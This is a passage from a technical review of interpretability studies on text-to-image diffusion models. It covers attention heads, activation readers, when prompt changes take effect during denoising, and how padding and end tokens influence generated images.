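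That decline weakens the evidence, since damage alone lowers a CLIP score. The ranking is also flawed because a prompt without a painter has no "Gogh" to measure. The comparison has to use a different word, so a neuron that responds to any painter's name would score highly. Switching off Van Gogh's neurons and then prompting for a Monet would show whether they are specific to Van Gogh. The researchers also measured success only on prompts they had also used for the ranking.

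Dropping neurons in these layers is unlikely to remove more than replacing the layers' whole prompt does, and even that often removes a style only partly. Human raters scored LocoGen's prompt swaps from 1 (not removed) to 5 (maximally removed), and a score of 2 or higher counted as a confirmed change. For styles, only 37.5 per cent of the scores were 4 or 5.

### Attention heads

An attention layer divides its queries, keys and values into several parts, applies the attention formula to each part separately and then combines the results. Each separate calculation is called a head. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has eight heads in each of its 16 cross-attention layers, or 128 in total, few enough to examine individually.

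Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored these heads for 34 broad concepts, such as materials, animals and colours, each represented by ten words. While the model generated 2,100 images, they took one word per concept at every step and checked which of the 34 words each head matched most strongly with the image. They then added a point to the head's score for that word's concept. Every head therefore gains a point for some concept at each step, even if it has little to do with any of the 34.

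Park and colleagues then tested the scores causally. For a picture of a copper object, they altered heads in order of their score for materials, multiplying each head's attention to the prompt's words by −2. The copper look disappeared after 11 heads when they started with the most relevant, and after 71 when they started with the least relevant. In Stable Diffusion XL, which has 1,300 heads, a sofa disappeared after 211 heads when they started with the most relevant and 711 when they started with the least. They call this weakening, but each altered head subtracts twice what it had previously added. Altering 11 heads this way could therefore remove the copper look even if switching them off would not.

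The scores are still useful for control. "Lavender" can be a colour or a plant, and Stable Diffusion often generates the wrong one. Park and colleagues strengthened the heads for the intended meaning and weakened those for the other. Over ten ambiguous prompts, this lowered the error rate, as judged by people, from 63.0 to 15.9 per cent. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses the same scores to select which heads to combine when mapping a word onto regions of a picture.

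Heads in the same layer can have quite different effects. In *Fine-Grained Perturbation Guidance via Attention Head Selection*, Ahn, Kang and colleagues (2025) disabled single heads in Stable Diffusion 3 by making each position attend only to itself. They then steered generation away from what the model predicted with the head disabled, which exaggerates whatever the head normally contributes. Using one head in layer 11 this way slanted the picture, while using others made it darker or bluer, and using two heads together combined their effects. Some layers that gave poor pictures when all their heads were used contained individual heads that gave good ones, which a score for the whole layer would hide. However, the researchers named these effects by looking at pictures, and they could do so for only some heads.

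In newer models, a head's attention to the prompt can be a poor guide to its importance. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, generated an apple and a banana with Qwen-Image-2512, which has 1,440 heads, and copied heads from the banana run into the apple run. Copying about 18 per cent of the heads was enough to transfer the banana when they started with those that attend least to the prompt's words, whereas starting with those that attend most barely transferred it.

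The heads' depth also mattered. Of these roughly 270 heads, the 89 in the first ten blocks were enough to turn the apple into a banana. The 96 in the middle forty blocks left it almost unchanged, and the 85 in the last ten changed it only with some distortion.

As with causal tracing, the copied activations may have contained part of a picture. Li and colleagues copied queries, keys and values computed from image positions as well as text, and they report that the prompt's meaning has entered the image vectors by the end of the first block. If so, heads that attend mostly to the image would be best at transferring a partly formed object, such as a banana.

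They also switched off the 288 heads that attend most to the prompt. This lowered the score on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects appear, only from 76.1 to 75.5, whereas switching off 288 random heads lowered it to 51.3. But they left every head active for the first fifth of the steps, when the object's identity is decided. The result therefore shows that the model can do without these prompt-reading heads later on, but not that the heads are "causally inert", as the paper claims.

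### Questions to a half-finished picture

Scoring components for an attribute such as "wet" or "looks like an oil painting" requires a differentiable function that measures the attribute. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, used a language model as this function. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions about the final picture from the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps. A small convolutional network compresses the activations at 1,024 image positions into 64 vectors, which take the place of words in the language model's input. They trained a separate version of the model for each of steps 6, 13 and 21, using about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 pictures.

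At step 6, the reader correctly answered 55.3 per cent of questions about things in the prompt and 66.6 per cent of questions about details the prompt had left open. A vision-language model given the blurry picture decoded from the same step scored 24.0 and 43.5 per cent. The baseline for the open details is 35.9 per cent, which the reader scored without any activations.

Accuracy improved little after step 6 on questions about spatial arrangement, lighting, viewpoint and whether an object is present, which suggests that the model sets these early. It improved much more on questions about textures, clothing, hair, colours and the exact identity of objects. Most of the gain for colour and material came between steps 6 and 13, and most of the gain for the number of objects between steps 13 and 21. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a wrong answer may only mean that the reader failed to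 extract information that was already there.

To find the components behind an attribute, they generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts such as "red door" and "blue door". Let $M$ be the log-probability that the reader gives to "red" minus the one it gives to "blue", and let $h_k$ be the output of component $k$ in each run. The component's score is

$$\big\langle\, h_k^{\text{red}} - h_k^{\text{blue}},\; \overline{\partial M / \partial h_k} \,\big\rangle .$$

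Like CAD's score, this score multiplies a change by a gradient, but the change is the difference between two runs instead of the change from setting a weight to zero. It also averages the gradient over 32 points between the two inputs, so it relies less on a straight-line approximation. The 1,375 scored components are MLPs, attention biases and attention heads. Each joint-attention head has separate scores for the contributions from text tokens and image tokens.

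They then replaced the top components' outputs at every step with those from the other run, and had a language model judge which value the new picture showed.

| Components swapped | Highest-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56% | 8% |
| 8 | 65% | 9% |
| 16 | 81% | 9% |
| 32 | 86% | 13% |

The averages cover five attributes with 16 pairs each, so one pair changes an attribute's success rate by about six percentage points. With 32 components, the swap worked for 94 per cent of pairs for saturation and for the main subject, but for 69 per cent for wetness.

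MLPs in the early blocks, especially the first, scored highly for every attribute, while most of the other top components varied by attribute. Yamamoto and colleagues conclude that the early MLPs are important for image generation in general. The MLPs' position in the network offers a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. The first MLP processes the latent almost directly, so its output from the blue-door run contains much of the blue-door picture. Its share of the total score also grew at later steps, when the latent contains more of the finished image.

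The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They trained each reader once, for a single model of a single size, and no human checked the language models' judgements. They also left the last three blocks unscored, because the reader receives activations from block 20, counting from zero.

Training can use the reader's gradients too. Yamamoto and colleagues trained small LoRA corrections that made the reader detect, for example, a pencil sketch. Under the strictest limit on how much the rest of the picture could change, the corrections produced the desired attribute in 41 per cent of pictures, against 17 per cent for Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains on pairs of text prompts.

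They also used this training to test the located components more cleanly, because it copies nothing from another picture. They confined the correction to eight components and tried to turn doors blue, make dry things wet, remove colour and turn photographs into oil paintings. The edits succeeded in 34 per cent of pictures on average with the eight components that scored highest for the attribute, compared with 17 per cent with the top eight for an unrelated attribute, the main subject, and 8 per cent with eight random components. So the ranking does find components that matter for a particular attribute, but their advantage is much smaller than the swaps suggest.

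## Changing the prompt partway through denoising

In a LocoGen swap, the chosen layers receive the other prompt at every denoising step, so the experiment can identify which layers matter for Van Gogh's style but not when. Other researchers instead change the prompt for all layers partway through denoising. They find that a night sky or a snowy season has to be in the prompt near the start, whereas glasses can often be added almost halfway through. For style, published findings on when the prompt matters range from the first steps to the last, largely because the experiments measure different things.

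### Concept insertion curves

*Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model starts with a neutral prompt, such as "a realistic photo of a person", and the researchers switch it to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step. Once the model finishes the image, a small vision-language model, Qwen-VL-3B, answers whether the person in it is old. The researchers repeat this for every possible switching step with 100 random seeds. The share of "yes" answers at each switching step forms the concept insertion curve.

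Their time axis $\tau$ runs from 1 (pure noise) down to 0 (the finished picture). If $C(\tau)$ is the success rate for a switch at $\tau$, the crossing time for a level $q$ is

$$\tau_q = \min\{\tau : C(\tau) \ge q\},$$

the latest moment at which a switch still succeeds with probability $q$. A high crossing time means that the concept has to enter early.

For accessories such as glasses in Stable Diffusion XL, the 70 per cent crossing time is 0.53 and the 50 per cent crossing time is 0.41. With the 40 steps used here, switching the prompt after about 19 steps puts the accessory on 70 people in 100, and switching after about 24 steps puts it on only 50. The difference between the two crossing times, 0.12 or about five steps, measures how quickly switching becomes less effective.

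| Model | Denoising completed at the 70% point | Denoising completed at the 50% point |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 42% | 54% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 47% | 59% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 38% | 47% |

These figures average over many accessories and settings. A concept that never reaches 70 per cent has no crossing time at that level, so the average leaves out the hardest cases.

The full study covers five models and about 800 concept descriptions, with each concept in eight contexts. Before the test, the researchers discard seeds that already show the concept under the neutral prompt. If too few seeds remain, they also use negative guidance to steer the neutral run away from the concept. This is a reasonable way to get a clean baseline, but it could make the concept harder to insert afterwards. The curves otherwise seem robust. Four vision-language models gave similar curves for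 animals, and rewording the prompts slightly changed the success rates but not their overall pattern.

### What has to enter early

In all five models, style, time of day, weather, season and colour had to be added to the prompt early in denoising, and their curves were steep. Age and gender could be added until about the middle. Accessories could usually be added later than any other human attribute, and in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, ethnicity could also be added later than age or gender.

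*SPARE* (2026) switched Stable Diffusion's prompt from "green apple" to "red apple" during denoising and found that the apple stayed green unless the switch happened in the very early steps.

A theory in *Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) may explain why such choices can become fixed quickly even though denoising is gradual. Suppose a model can draw either green apples or red ones. Under heavy noise, a latent could belong to either group. Once the noise is small compared with the distance between the groups, the latent clearly belongs to one of them, and further denoising keeps it there. Li and Chen prove bounds on the interval in which this happens for certain mixtures of distributions, based on the separation between groups and the spread within them. Changing day to night alters almost every part of a picture, so the two groups should be far apart and separate while there is still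 a lot of noise. Adding a pair of glasses changes much less, so those groups should separate later. The proof doesn't cover real photographs, and Li and Chen describe their tests on Stable Diffusion as preliminary.

Concepts generally became fixed earlier in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev than in the other three models. Both are rectified-flow models, which learn to move from noise to a picture along nearly straight paths. PixArt-α is a transformer like them but was grouped with the U-Net models, where concepts became fixed later, so the transformer architecture doesn't seem to be the reason. However, part of the gap could arise because Sammani and colleagues align the models by timestep, and the same timestep can leave different amounts of noise in the latent in different models.

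Context can reverse which of two concepts can be added later. In XL, a baby could be added later in a playground than at a bus stop, while a teenager could be added later at the bus stop. Medical scrubs could be added later in a hospital than on a street, and a suit later on the street. Unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, generally had to be introduced early. Using a single deadline for "clothing" or "age" would therefore mislead an editor, as would using a single layer for every painter.

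Adding a second concept can also change how late in denoising a concept can be inserted. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, "female" and "sketch" could each be inserted later when the researchers added them together than when they added either alone. Most of the other pairs they show behaved much as expected from the concepts' separate curves.

### Removing a concept

To test deletion, the researchers start with a prompt that contains the concept, then switch to the neutral one. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, deletion generally stopped working considerably earlier than insertion. They suggest that the early steps prime the model towards the concept, and treat the deletion curves as secondary because they are harder to interpret.

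The two tests are also asymmetric. When the new prompt asks for an old person, guidance pushes the picture towards old age at every remaining step. When the new prompt asks only for a person, an old person already satisfies it, so nothing pushes the picture away from wrinkles. A switch from "night" to "morning" is different because the new prompt contradicts the old one, and the researchers note that such pairs have differently shaped curves. Leaving a word out halfway is therefore a weak way to suppress a concept, and its failure doesn't prove that the model could no longer have removed the concept.

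### Edits timed by the curve

The same switch can be used to edit images. The user picks a success rate, looks up the corresponding step and changes the prompt there. Sammani and colleagues compared this method with two other editors on 88 pairs of prompts, with 20 seeds each. One editor combines null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt, and the other, Stable Flow, makes edits through selected layers. All three scores below come from CLIP. The last compares the change between the pictures with the change between the prompts.

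| Edit | Similarity to the original picture | Match with the new prompt | Match between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null-text inversion with Prompt-to-Prompt | 0.867 | 0.222 | 0.098 |
| Stable Flow | 0.832 | 0.215 | 0.063 |
| Switch at the 30% point | 0.934 | 0.213 | 0.101 |
| Switch at the 50% point | 0.889 | 0.224 | 0.139 |
| Switch at the 70% point | 0.835 | 0.234 | 0.168 |
| Switch at the 90% point | 0.768 | 0.245 | 0.196 |

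An earlier switch makes the concept stronger but changes more of the picture. The researchers recommend 50 to 70 per cent. At 50 per cent, the timed switch scores better than both rival methods on all three measures, but at 70 per cent it preserves less of the original than Prompt-to-Prompt.

However, the preservation scores overstate how well successful edits preserve the original picture. At the 50 per cent point, the concept should by definition be missing from about half the pictures, and a failed edit usually leaves the original almost intact. Averaging over successes and failures therefore makes the pictures look well preserved even if the successful edits change a great deal. Scoring only the pictures in which the concept appeared would be a fairer comparison.

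### Two earlier accounts

Wu, Liu and colleagues used a prompt switch to separate content from style in *Uncovering the Disentanglement Capability in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2022). They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the prompts "a photo of person" and "a photo of person with smile", with the same starting noise. Using the second prompt throughout produced a different person. When they started with the first prompt and switched to the second at $0.7T$, after 30 per cent of the denoising, the person stayed the same and smiled.

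They then replaced the abrupt switch with a mixture of the two text embeddings,

$$c_t = \lambda_t\, c^{(1)} + (1-\lambda_t)\, c^{(0)},$$

where $c^{(0)}$ is the neutral prompt and $c^{(1)}$ the one with the added attribute. They learned one weight $\lambda_t$ for each of the 50 steps. One part of the training objective rewarded the new attribute, and another penalised changes to the content. The learned weights also worked on other pictures of the same kind of object.

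This method could turn a castle into a child's drawing, change the weather or make a person look angry, but it failed on hats, earrings and cake toppings. Accessories have one of the latest deadlines in the insertion curves, but those curves measure only whether a vision-language model detected the accessory. Wu and colleagues counted an edit as a failure if adding the earrings also changed the person's identity, so an accessory that can be inserted late can still fail their test.

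In *ProSpect*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2023) divided the denoising of Stable Diffusion 1.4 into ten stages and gave each its own prompt. They concluded that the model generates layout first, then content, then material and style. When they added the word "yarn" to a prompt for a sphere during the first fifth of denoising, the background and colours changed but the sphere did not become woolly. Adding it during the last fifth gave the sphere a woollen texture.

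They explain the order by spatial frequency, which is low for a picture's broad arrangement and high for its fine texture. When they decoded the model's prediction of the finished picture at successive steps, its high-frequency content gradually increased. This fits the yarn example well, but it doesn't imply that every style comes late.

Their own test with two painters shows why. They replaced the painter's name with just "a painting" during part of the run:

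| Steps without the name (of 1,000, counted from the start) | Monet | Picasso |
|---|---|---|
| 0–500 | content changes, style remains | style disappears |
| 500–800 | brushstrokes disappear | little effect |

Monet's style depends heavily on brushwork, which the model can still add in the second half of denoising, while Picasso's depends on the shapes of things, which the model determines earlier. The frequency account can explain both results only if "style" isn't a single stage at the end. The evidence for each painter is a few pictures, so the exact boundaries are uncertain.

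### Why style comes early in one test and late in another

The results conflict partly because the studies tested different kinds of style. Sammani and colleagues tested broad categories such as sketch, painting and realistic photograph. Turning a half-finished photograph into a sketch means changing almost everything in it. In the Monet test, the picture was already a painting when his name was added to the prompt, so the model only had to change the brushwork.

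An insertion curve also measures the latest point at which a concept can be added to the prompt successfully, so a concept that takes many steps to draw can look like one that the model decides early. Suppose that a style needs guidance for 30 of the 50 steps, and that every step contributes equally. The latest successful switch would come after step 20, and the curve would place style early, although steps 21 to 50 matter just as much as the first 20. If glasses need only ten steps, they could be added as late as step 40.

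Another approach gives the model a prompt or reference during only part of denoising. Dong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Stylized Image Generation via IP-Cross-Attention Rearrangement*, did this with a reference picture supplied through IP-Adapter. During roughly the first 30 per cent of steps, the reference mainly affected layout and colour. In the middle it contributed content and style, and during the last 30 per cent mostly texture and fine detail. However, their style score compares whole pictures, so both copied objects and copied brushwork could raise it.

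Experiments on internal features also indicate that style is set in the middle of denoising. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from three points in Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising process. These autoencoders break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Strengthening a feature for a cartoon look in the middle stage changed the style without changing the composition. The equivalent intervention early on changed the composition without producing a cartoon, and at the end it changed only small textures.

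The early failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the feature tested early may never have represented cartoons. The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each moment, so they had to find a counterpart to the cartoon feature among the early features. They matched features by the names of the objects that tend to appear where each one is active, and those names carry little information about style.

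Reading information out of the network is a separate matter again. Tinaz and colleagues could predict roughly where objects would appear from activations at the very first step, before the model's output showed any recognisable shape. The overlap between predicted and actual regions was only about 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but layout had clearly begun to form. Their spatial interventions could still move objects at that stage. So information can be readable before it is fixed. (In Yamamoto and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the readability of colours and textures continued to improve well after that of layout.)

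*CAST* (2026) measured how well the model's prediction of the finished picture matched the prompt at each step. The match rose steeply, then levelled off after about 11 per cent of denoising in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 per cent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 per cent in FLUX.2-dev. This suggests that newer models also settle the main content early, though a single CLIP score for the whole prompt can't show whether the brushwork is finished.

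Refinement can continue long after that. Bandara, Kumari and Cheung (2026), in *Not All Steps Matter*, compared the cross-attention outputs for prompts with and without each of 36 concepts at each of 30 steps in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The difference faded fastest for unsafe content such as nudity or violence, more slowly for objects, and slowest for styles. The order was the same in Stable Diffusion XL. The comparison measures how strongly the words alter the layers' output, not how much the picture changes as a result. Still, it could reconcile the other findings, because a style may need to enter early and also stay in the prompt for a long time.

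The order also depends on how a model builds its pictures. *ATLAS* (2026) tested an autoregressive model that generates a picture at successively finer scales instead of removing noise. When the researchers switched prompts after the third scale, colour and texture resembled the original prompt more than the new one, so this model doesn't leave texture until the end.

### Layers and steps together

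With 16 cross-attention layers and 50 steps, Stable Diffusion 1.5 has 800 combinations of layer and step. LocoGen's swap in layers 8 and 9 changes 100 of them together, so it can't show which were needed. If only the first 20 steps mattered for the style, 60 of the changes would be unnecessary, and some might damage other parts of the picture. Bandara and colleagues make the same objection to erasure methods that apply equal suppression at every step.

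Voynov and colleagues averaged attention over all steps when they compared coarse and fine layers, which can also hide changes in what a layer does. A layer that attends mostly to the object at first and to its colour later would appear to attend to both throughout. Prompt switching distinguishes steps but not layers, since every layer receives the new prompt and the curve can't show which of them used it.

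Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth Multiple Words*, varied the prompt by both layer and denoising stage. They divided the 16 layers of Stable Diffusion into three groups and the denoising into four stages, then put conflicting words into different cells of the resulting grid. In one example, the prompts included four colors (red, green, blue and white), three animals, two postures and two styles. The model generated a red standing cat in the style of an oil painting, so they could look up which cells had contained those words.

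| Attribute | Layers | Part of denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | coarse (6–9) | first 20% |
| Colour and style | moderate (3–5 and 10–13) | first 40% |
| Object | coarse (6–9) | from 20% to 80% |

This table numbers layers from 1. By that count, LocoGen's two style layers are 9 and 10, one in the coarse group and one in the moderate group, so the two studies agree only partly. Agarwal and colleagues also found no effect from the outermost layers, which Voynov and colleagues had found necessary for colour.

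The grid shows differences that a study of layers or timesteps alone would miss. Layout and colour both enter early but through different layers, while layout and object enter through the same layers but mainly at different times. These conclusions rest on a handful of worked examples. A word may also have the strongest effect because it occupies more cells than the other words, not because it occupies the right ones. Repeating the experiment with many seeds, and moving each word through the cells in turn, would be a much stronger test.

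Style-transfer methods now also vary the strength of the reference picture by block and step. Dong and colleagues set a separate strength for each combination and raise it in the shallow and intermediate blocks during the middle of denoising, which brings in more style with less unwanted content. *Scheduled Style Injection* (2026) found early layers and early steps more sensitive to content. Its schedule over layers preserved content better than a constant strength, but was no better on a combined measure of style and content (27.47 against 27.43, where lower is better).

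A layer study that ignores time is probably less accurate for some layers than for others. *Conditional Balance* ranked XL's layers by their sensitivity to style and geometry at each step. Most kept a similar rank throughout, but some changed. *DifFRACT* found that features in FLUX.1 generally depend more on the prompt at first and more on the developing image later. A layer may therefore respond well to a change of prompt at the start and hardly at all near the end.

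*Meltdown* has the most complete grid, covering all 32 blocks of a 3D shape model at all eight steps. Restoring an activation inside a block repaired the shape in only 8 of the 256 combinations. Seven of those were in the first or last block and involved only a feedforward layer, while the eighth was the cross-attention output the paper had already identified. A coarser grid for painters' styles would be feasible. Combining Stable Diffusion 1.5's 15 pairs of neighbouring layers with five stages of denoising would give 75 cells, five times as many as LocoGen's search over pairs.

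## Replacing padding and end-of-sequence tokens

An experimenter can choose which of the prompt's token positions to change, as well as which layer and step. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the words "a blue bird" take up 3 of the 77 positions, but the cross-attention layers also read the other 74. Some researchers have concluded that models ignore the padding after the words, while others have found that the tokens after the words matter more than the words themselves. Most of this conflict comes from differences in what each study counted as padding.

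### What fills the empty positions

Networks process prompts in batches, and every prompt in a batch must have the same length. The tokenizer puts a start token before the words and an end-of-sequence token (called the "end token" here and EOS or EOT elsewhere) after them, then repeats a filler token until the sequence reaches the required length. Language models normally mask this padding so that it has no effect, but many text-to-image models do not.

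The filler differs between models, as their tokenizer files show:

| Model | Padding token |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 | the end token again |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | an exclamation mark, which is token 0 in CLIP's dictionary |
| Stable Diffusion XL | the end token in one encoder, an exclamation mark in the other |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | as in XL, plus T5's own padding token |
| FLUX | T5's own padding token |

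CLIP's causal mask makes the end token the first position that can attend to the whole prompt. OpenAI matched the vector at this position with images during training, so the encoder learned to summarise the caption there. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, each repeated end token can also attend to the full prompt and probably forms a similar summary. An exclamation mark in the same place can attend to just as much of the prompt, but the encoder wasn't trained to summarise the caption at that token.

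### Clean padding after the text encoder

Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, tested whether padding affects the images made by six models. They first encoded a sequence made only of padding to get prompt-free vectors. They then encoded a real prompt and replaced either its padding or its words with those vectors. If the padding matters, replacing it should change the image, and replacing the words should leave some of the prompt's content in place.

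The experiment used 500 prompts with 10 seeds each, or 5,000 pictures per condition. The Kernel Inception Distance (KID) compares these with pictures from the full prompt. It measures how much two sets of images differ in the features that an image classifier extracts, so a lower KID means the sets are more similar.

| Model | KID with the words and clean padding | KID with only the prompt's padding |
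|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| FLUX | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| LLaMA-UNet | 7.37 | 0.48 |
| LDM | 0.88 | 4.53 |

In the first three models, clean padding left the pictures almost unchanged, and the original padding alone produced pictures unrelated to the prompt. The paper reports the same outcome for Stable Diffusion XL, which has no KID score. The results differed for LDM, a forerunner of Stable Diffusion, and LLaMA-UNet, which connects a language model to a U-Net. In LLaMA-UNet, the padding alone produced pictures much closer to the normal ones than the words alone did.

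Toker and colleagues attribute the difference to training. The text encoders in LDM and LLaMA-UNet were trained to help generate images, whereas the other models use frozen encoders. Two models are limited evidence, but a further test supports this explanation. LLaMA's encoder was trained with a LoRA correction, and when the researchers scaled that correction down, fewer padding positions carried information about the prompt. This information was concentrated in the padding nearest the prompt's words. Images made from the first fifth of the padding had a CLIP score of 0.30, compared with 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third.

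### End tokens against words

Yi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, swapped the end tokens between the two prompts in each of 3,000 pairs in Stable Diffusion 1.5. For example, when the model received the words "a brown chair" with the end tokens of "a blue bird", it drew a partly brown bird. On all three of their automatic measures, the pictures were a closer match to the prompt that supplied the end tokens than to the one that supplied the words.

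| Measure | Match with the prompt that supplied the words | Match with the prompt that supplied the end tokens |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 0.236 | 0.276 |
| BLIP-VQA, a question-answering model | 0.333 | 0.444 |
| MiniGPT-4, a vision-language model | 0.647 | 0.721 |

The margins are modest, and the words still had some influence. Adjectives may survive because a colour or texture can be applied to whatever shape the end tokens have set, while a second noun would need a different shape.

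In another test, Yi and colleagues kept each prompt's own tokens but overwrote one group with zeros or random noise.

| Words | End tokens | CLIP score | BLIP-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | 0.311 | 0.900 |
| zeros | kept | 0.300 | 0.747 |
| noise | kept | 0.301 | 0.767 |
| kept | zeros | 0.241 | 0.539 |
| kept | noise | 0.215 | 0.361 |

Losing every word therefore cost much less than losing the end tokens.

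The end tokens influence the image mainly through their value vectors. When Yi and colleagues exchanged only the keys, the image still followed the words, with a CLIP score of 0.313 against 0.188 for the other prompt. When they exchanged only the values, the scores were 0.254 and 0.263, respectively. They attribute this to the start token, which contains nothing about the prompt but receives more than 90 per cent of the attention. Changing the end tokens' keys can only redistribute the small remainder, whereas changing their values alters the information they contribute.

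The end tokens also act early. Using the other prompt's end tokens for the first few of 50 steps was almost as effective as using them throughout. When the researchers dropped the whole prompt for the last 30 steps, the pictures still had a similarity of 0.971 to those made with the prompt throughout, and generation took 27 per cent less time. Dropping it for the last 40 lowered the similarity to 0.838. PixArt-α depended on the text for longer, with a similarity of only 0.744 when the last 30 steps had no prompt. These scores compare whole pictures, so they could easily miss a loss of brushwork such as Monet's, which the model is still adding in the second half of denoising.

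### Why the studies seem to disagree

Yi and colleagues exchanged all of a prompt's end tokens together, including those that serve as padding. The prompt "a blue bird" has 73 end-token vectors and only 3 word vectors. To test whether the number of end tokens matters, they repeated the prompt's words so that fewer end tokens fitted in, and the pictures shifted towards what the words described. Repeating the words also added word tokens, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer end tokens, but it suggests that end tokens dominate partly because there are so many of them.

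Toker and colleagues, in contrast, appear to have left the first end token with the words. In an appendix, they replaced every token except that one. The CLIP score fell only from 0.33 to 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2, and in XL it fell from 0.34 to 0.30. Had they counted this token as padding, the padding alone would have produced recognisable pictures. Their "words only" condition thus included a summary of the whole prompt. They found that the model can do without the filler after the first end token, which is compatible with the end token being very important.

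The models still differ, as masking tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by Yu and colleagues show. With the prompt "A photo of dog", they masked positions 1 to 5, which hold the four words and the first end token, and the model still drew a dog. It no longer drew one when they masked positions 1 to 11. Masking positions 40 to 76 made little difference. So in this model the first few repeated end tokens carry information about the prompt, even though its text encoder is frozen.

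This result is a counterexample to the rule that models with frozen encoders ignore padding. Toker and colleagues did not test Stable Diffusion 1, and the choice of padding token is a plausible reason for the difference, since Stable Diffusion 2 pads with exclamation marks instead of repeated end tokens. Stable Diffusion XL fits this explanation less well because one of its encoders pads with end tokens, although the other supplies 1,280 of the 2,048 numbers in each text vector. Replacing only the repeated end tokens in Stable Diffusion 1.5, over many prompts, would show how much they contribute beyond the first end token.

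Yu and colleagues compared equal numbers of word and padding positions and concluded that words matter more. This result and Yi and colleagues' apparently opposite one can both hold, because a single word can matter more than a single padding token even when 73 end tokens together matter more than three words.

They also say the padding carries style, because they turned a picture of a waterfall into a cartoon by keeping the original words and taking the padding from a style prompt. Yi and colleagues' swaps changed the object instead. The two results are compatible if the style prompt also mentioned the waterfall, because its end tokens would then specify the same content in a different style.

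A single end token may be enough for a simple prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STEDiff*, found that one produced a picture similar to that from the full set. They also found that repeats of the end token became less similar to the first with distance, especially in complex prompts. Their method splits a prompt such as "a man riding a bicycle and a woman walking a dog" into two, strengthens the main components of each part's text vectors, and puts the results back into the full prompt. Two additional losses adjust the latent during the early steps.

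The complete method scored 0.701 for matching colours to objects, compared with 0.637 for XL. Without the two losses it scored only 0.565. The gain over XL therefore doesn't show that strengthening the end tokens helps.

### Padding as working memory

In Stable Diffusion 2, the text vectors stay the same throughout denoising, so padding that starts empty stays empty. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, text and image positions attend to each other, and the network can write information into the padding as it works. Toker and colleagues therefore also made their replacements inside the denoiser, before every attention block at every step. They ran the full prompt and a prompt of pure padding side by side and copied vectors from one run into the other. They give scores only for FLUX:

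| Text positions kept from the full prompt | Similarity to the normal picture | Match with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| all | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| words | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| padding | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| first fifth of the padding | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| second fifth of the padding | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| none | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The padding had gained information during denoising. For "a cozy living room with a raccoon napping on the couch", it produced a cosy image that otherwise matched the prompt poorly. Toker and colleagues compare this padding to registers, which are positions that a network uses to store intermediate results.

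The scores for padding alone probably overstate its role. The padding vectors had already absorbed information from the full run's image when the researchers copied them, so the copying could transfer part of a picture, as in causal tracing. The row for words alone is better evidence about normal generation. Without its usual padding, the model followed the prompt equally well but drew a somewhat different picture.

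Padding can take on such a role without any words. *Seg4Diff* (2025), a study of diffusion transformers, reports that when a model received an empty prompt, individual padding tokens attended to distinct regions of the picture.

Qwen-Image's text encoder is a vision-language model that takes input formatted as a conversation, so five fixed template tokens follow every prompt. Li and colleagues replaced these tokens' vectors with their average over 100 prompts. On 40 other prompts, the median similarity to the normal picture was 0.99, although a few pictures lost their object. Like CLIP's end token, the template tokens come after the prompt and can attend to all of it, but they contain very little of it.

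Inside the denoiser, however, these template tokens become important. On short prompts, they receive 76 per cent of the attention from image positions to text. When Li and colleagues cut off the template tokens' attention to the prompt's words while the model drew an apple, the apple stayed intact. Cutting off their attention to the image in the first two blocks destroyed it. They conclude that the prompt's meaning enters the image in the first block, the template tokens take it from the image in the second, and later blocks retrieve it from those tokens.

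The evidence for this route comes mostly from one example, an apple in a single denoising step. The template tokens also look less essential because switching off the 288 heads that attend most to them in the last 80 per cent of steps lowered the GenEval score from 76.1 to 69.6, a much smaller drop than switching off random heads caused.

High attention is a poor guide to a token's function. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, suppressed the tokens that received unusually high attention at each step. This changed the pictures more than removing random tokens did, but it did not lower standard measures of how well the pictures matched the prompt.

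Researchers can also influence the unfinished picture through the joint attention between text and image. Dahary, Koren and Garibi (2026) did this in FLUX to get more varied pictures from one prompt (*On-the-fly Repulsion in the Contextual Space for Rich Diversity in Diffusion Transformers*).

### Consequences for edits at the last subject token

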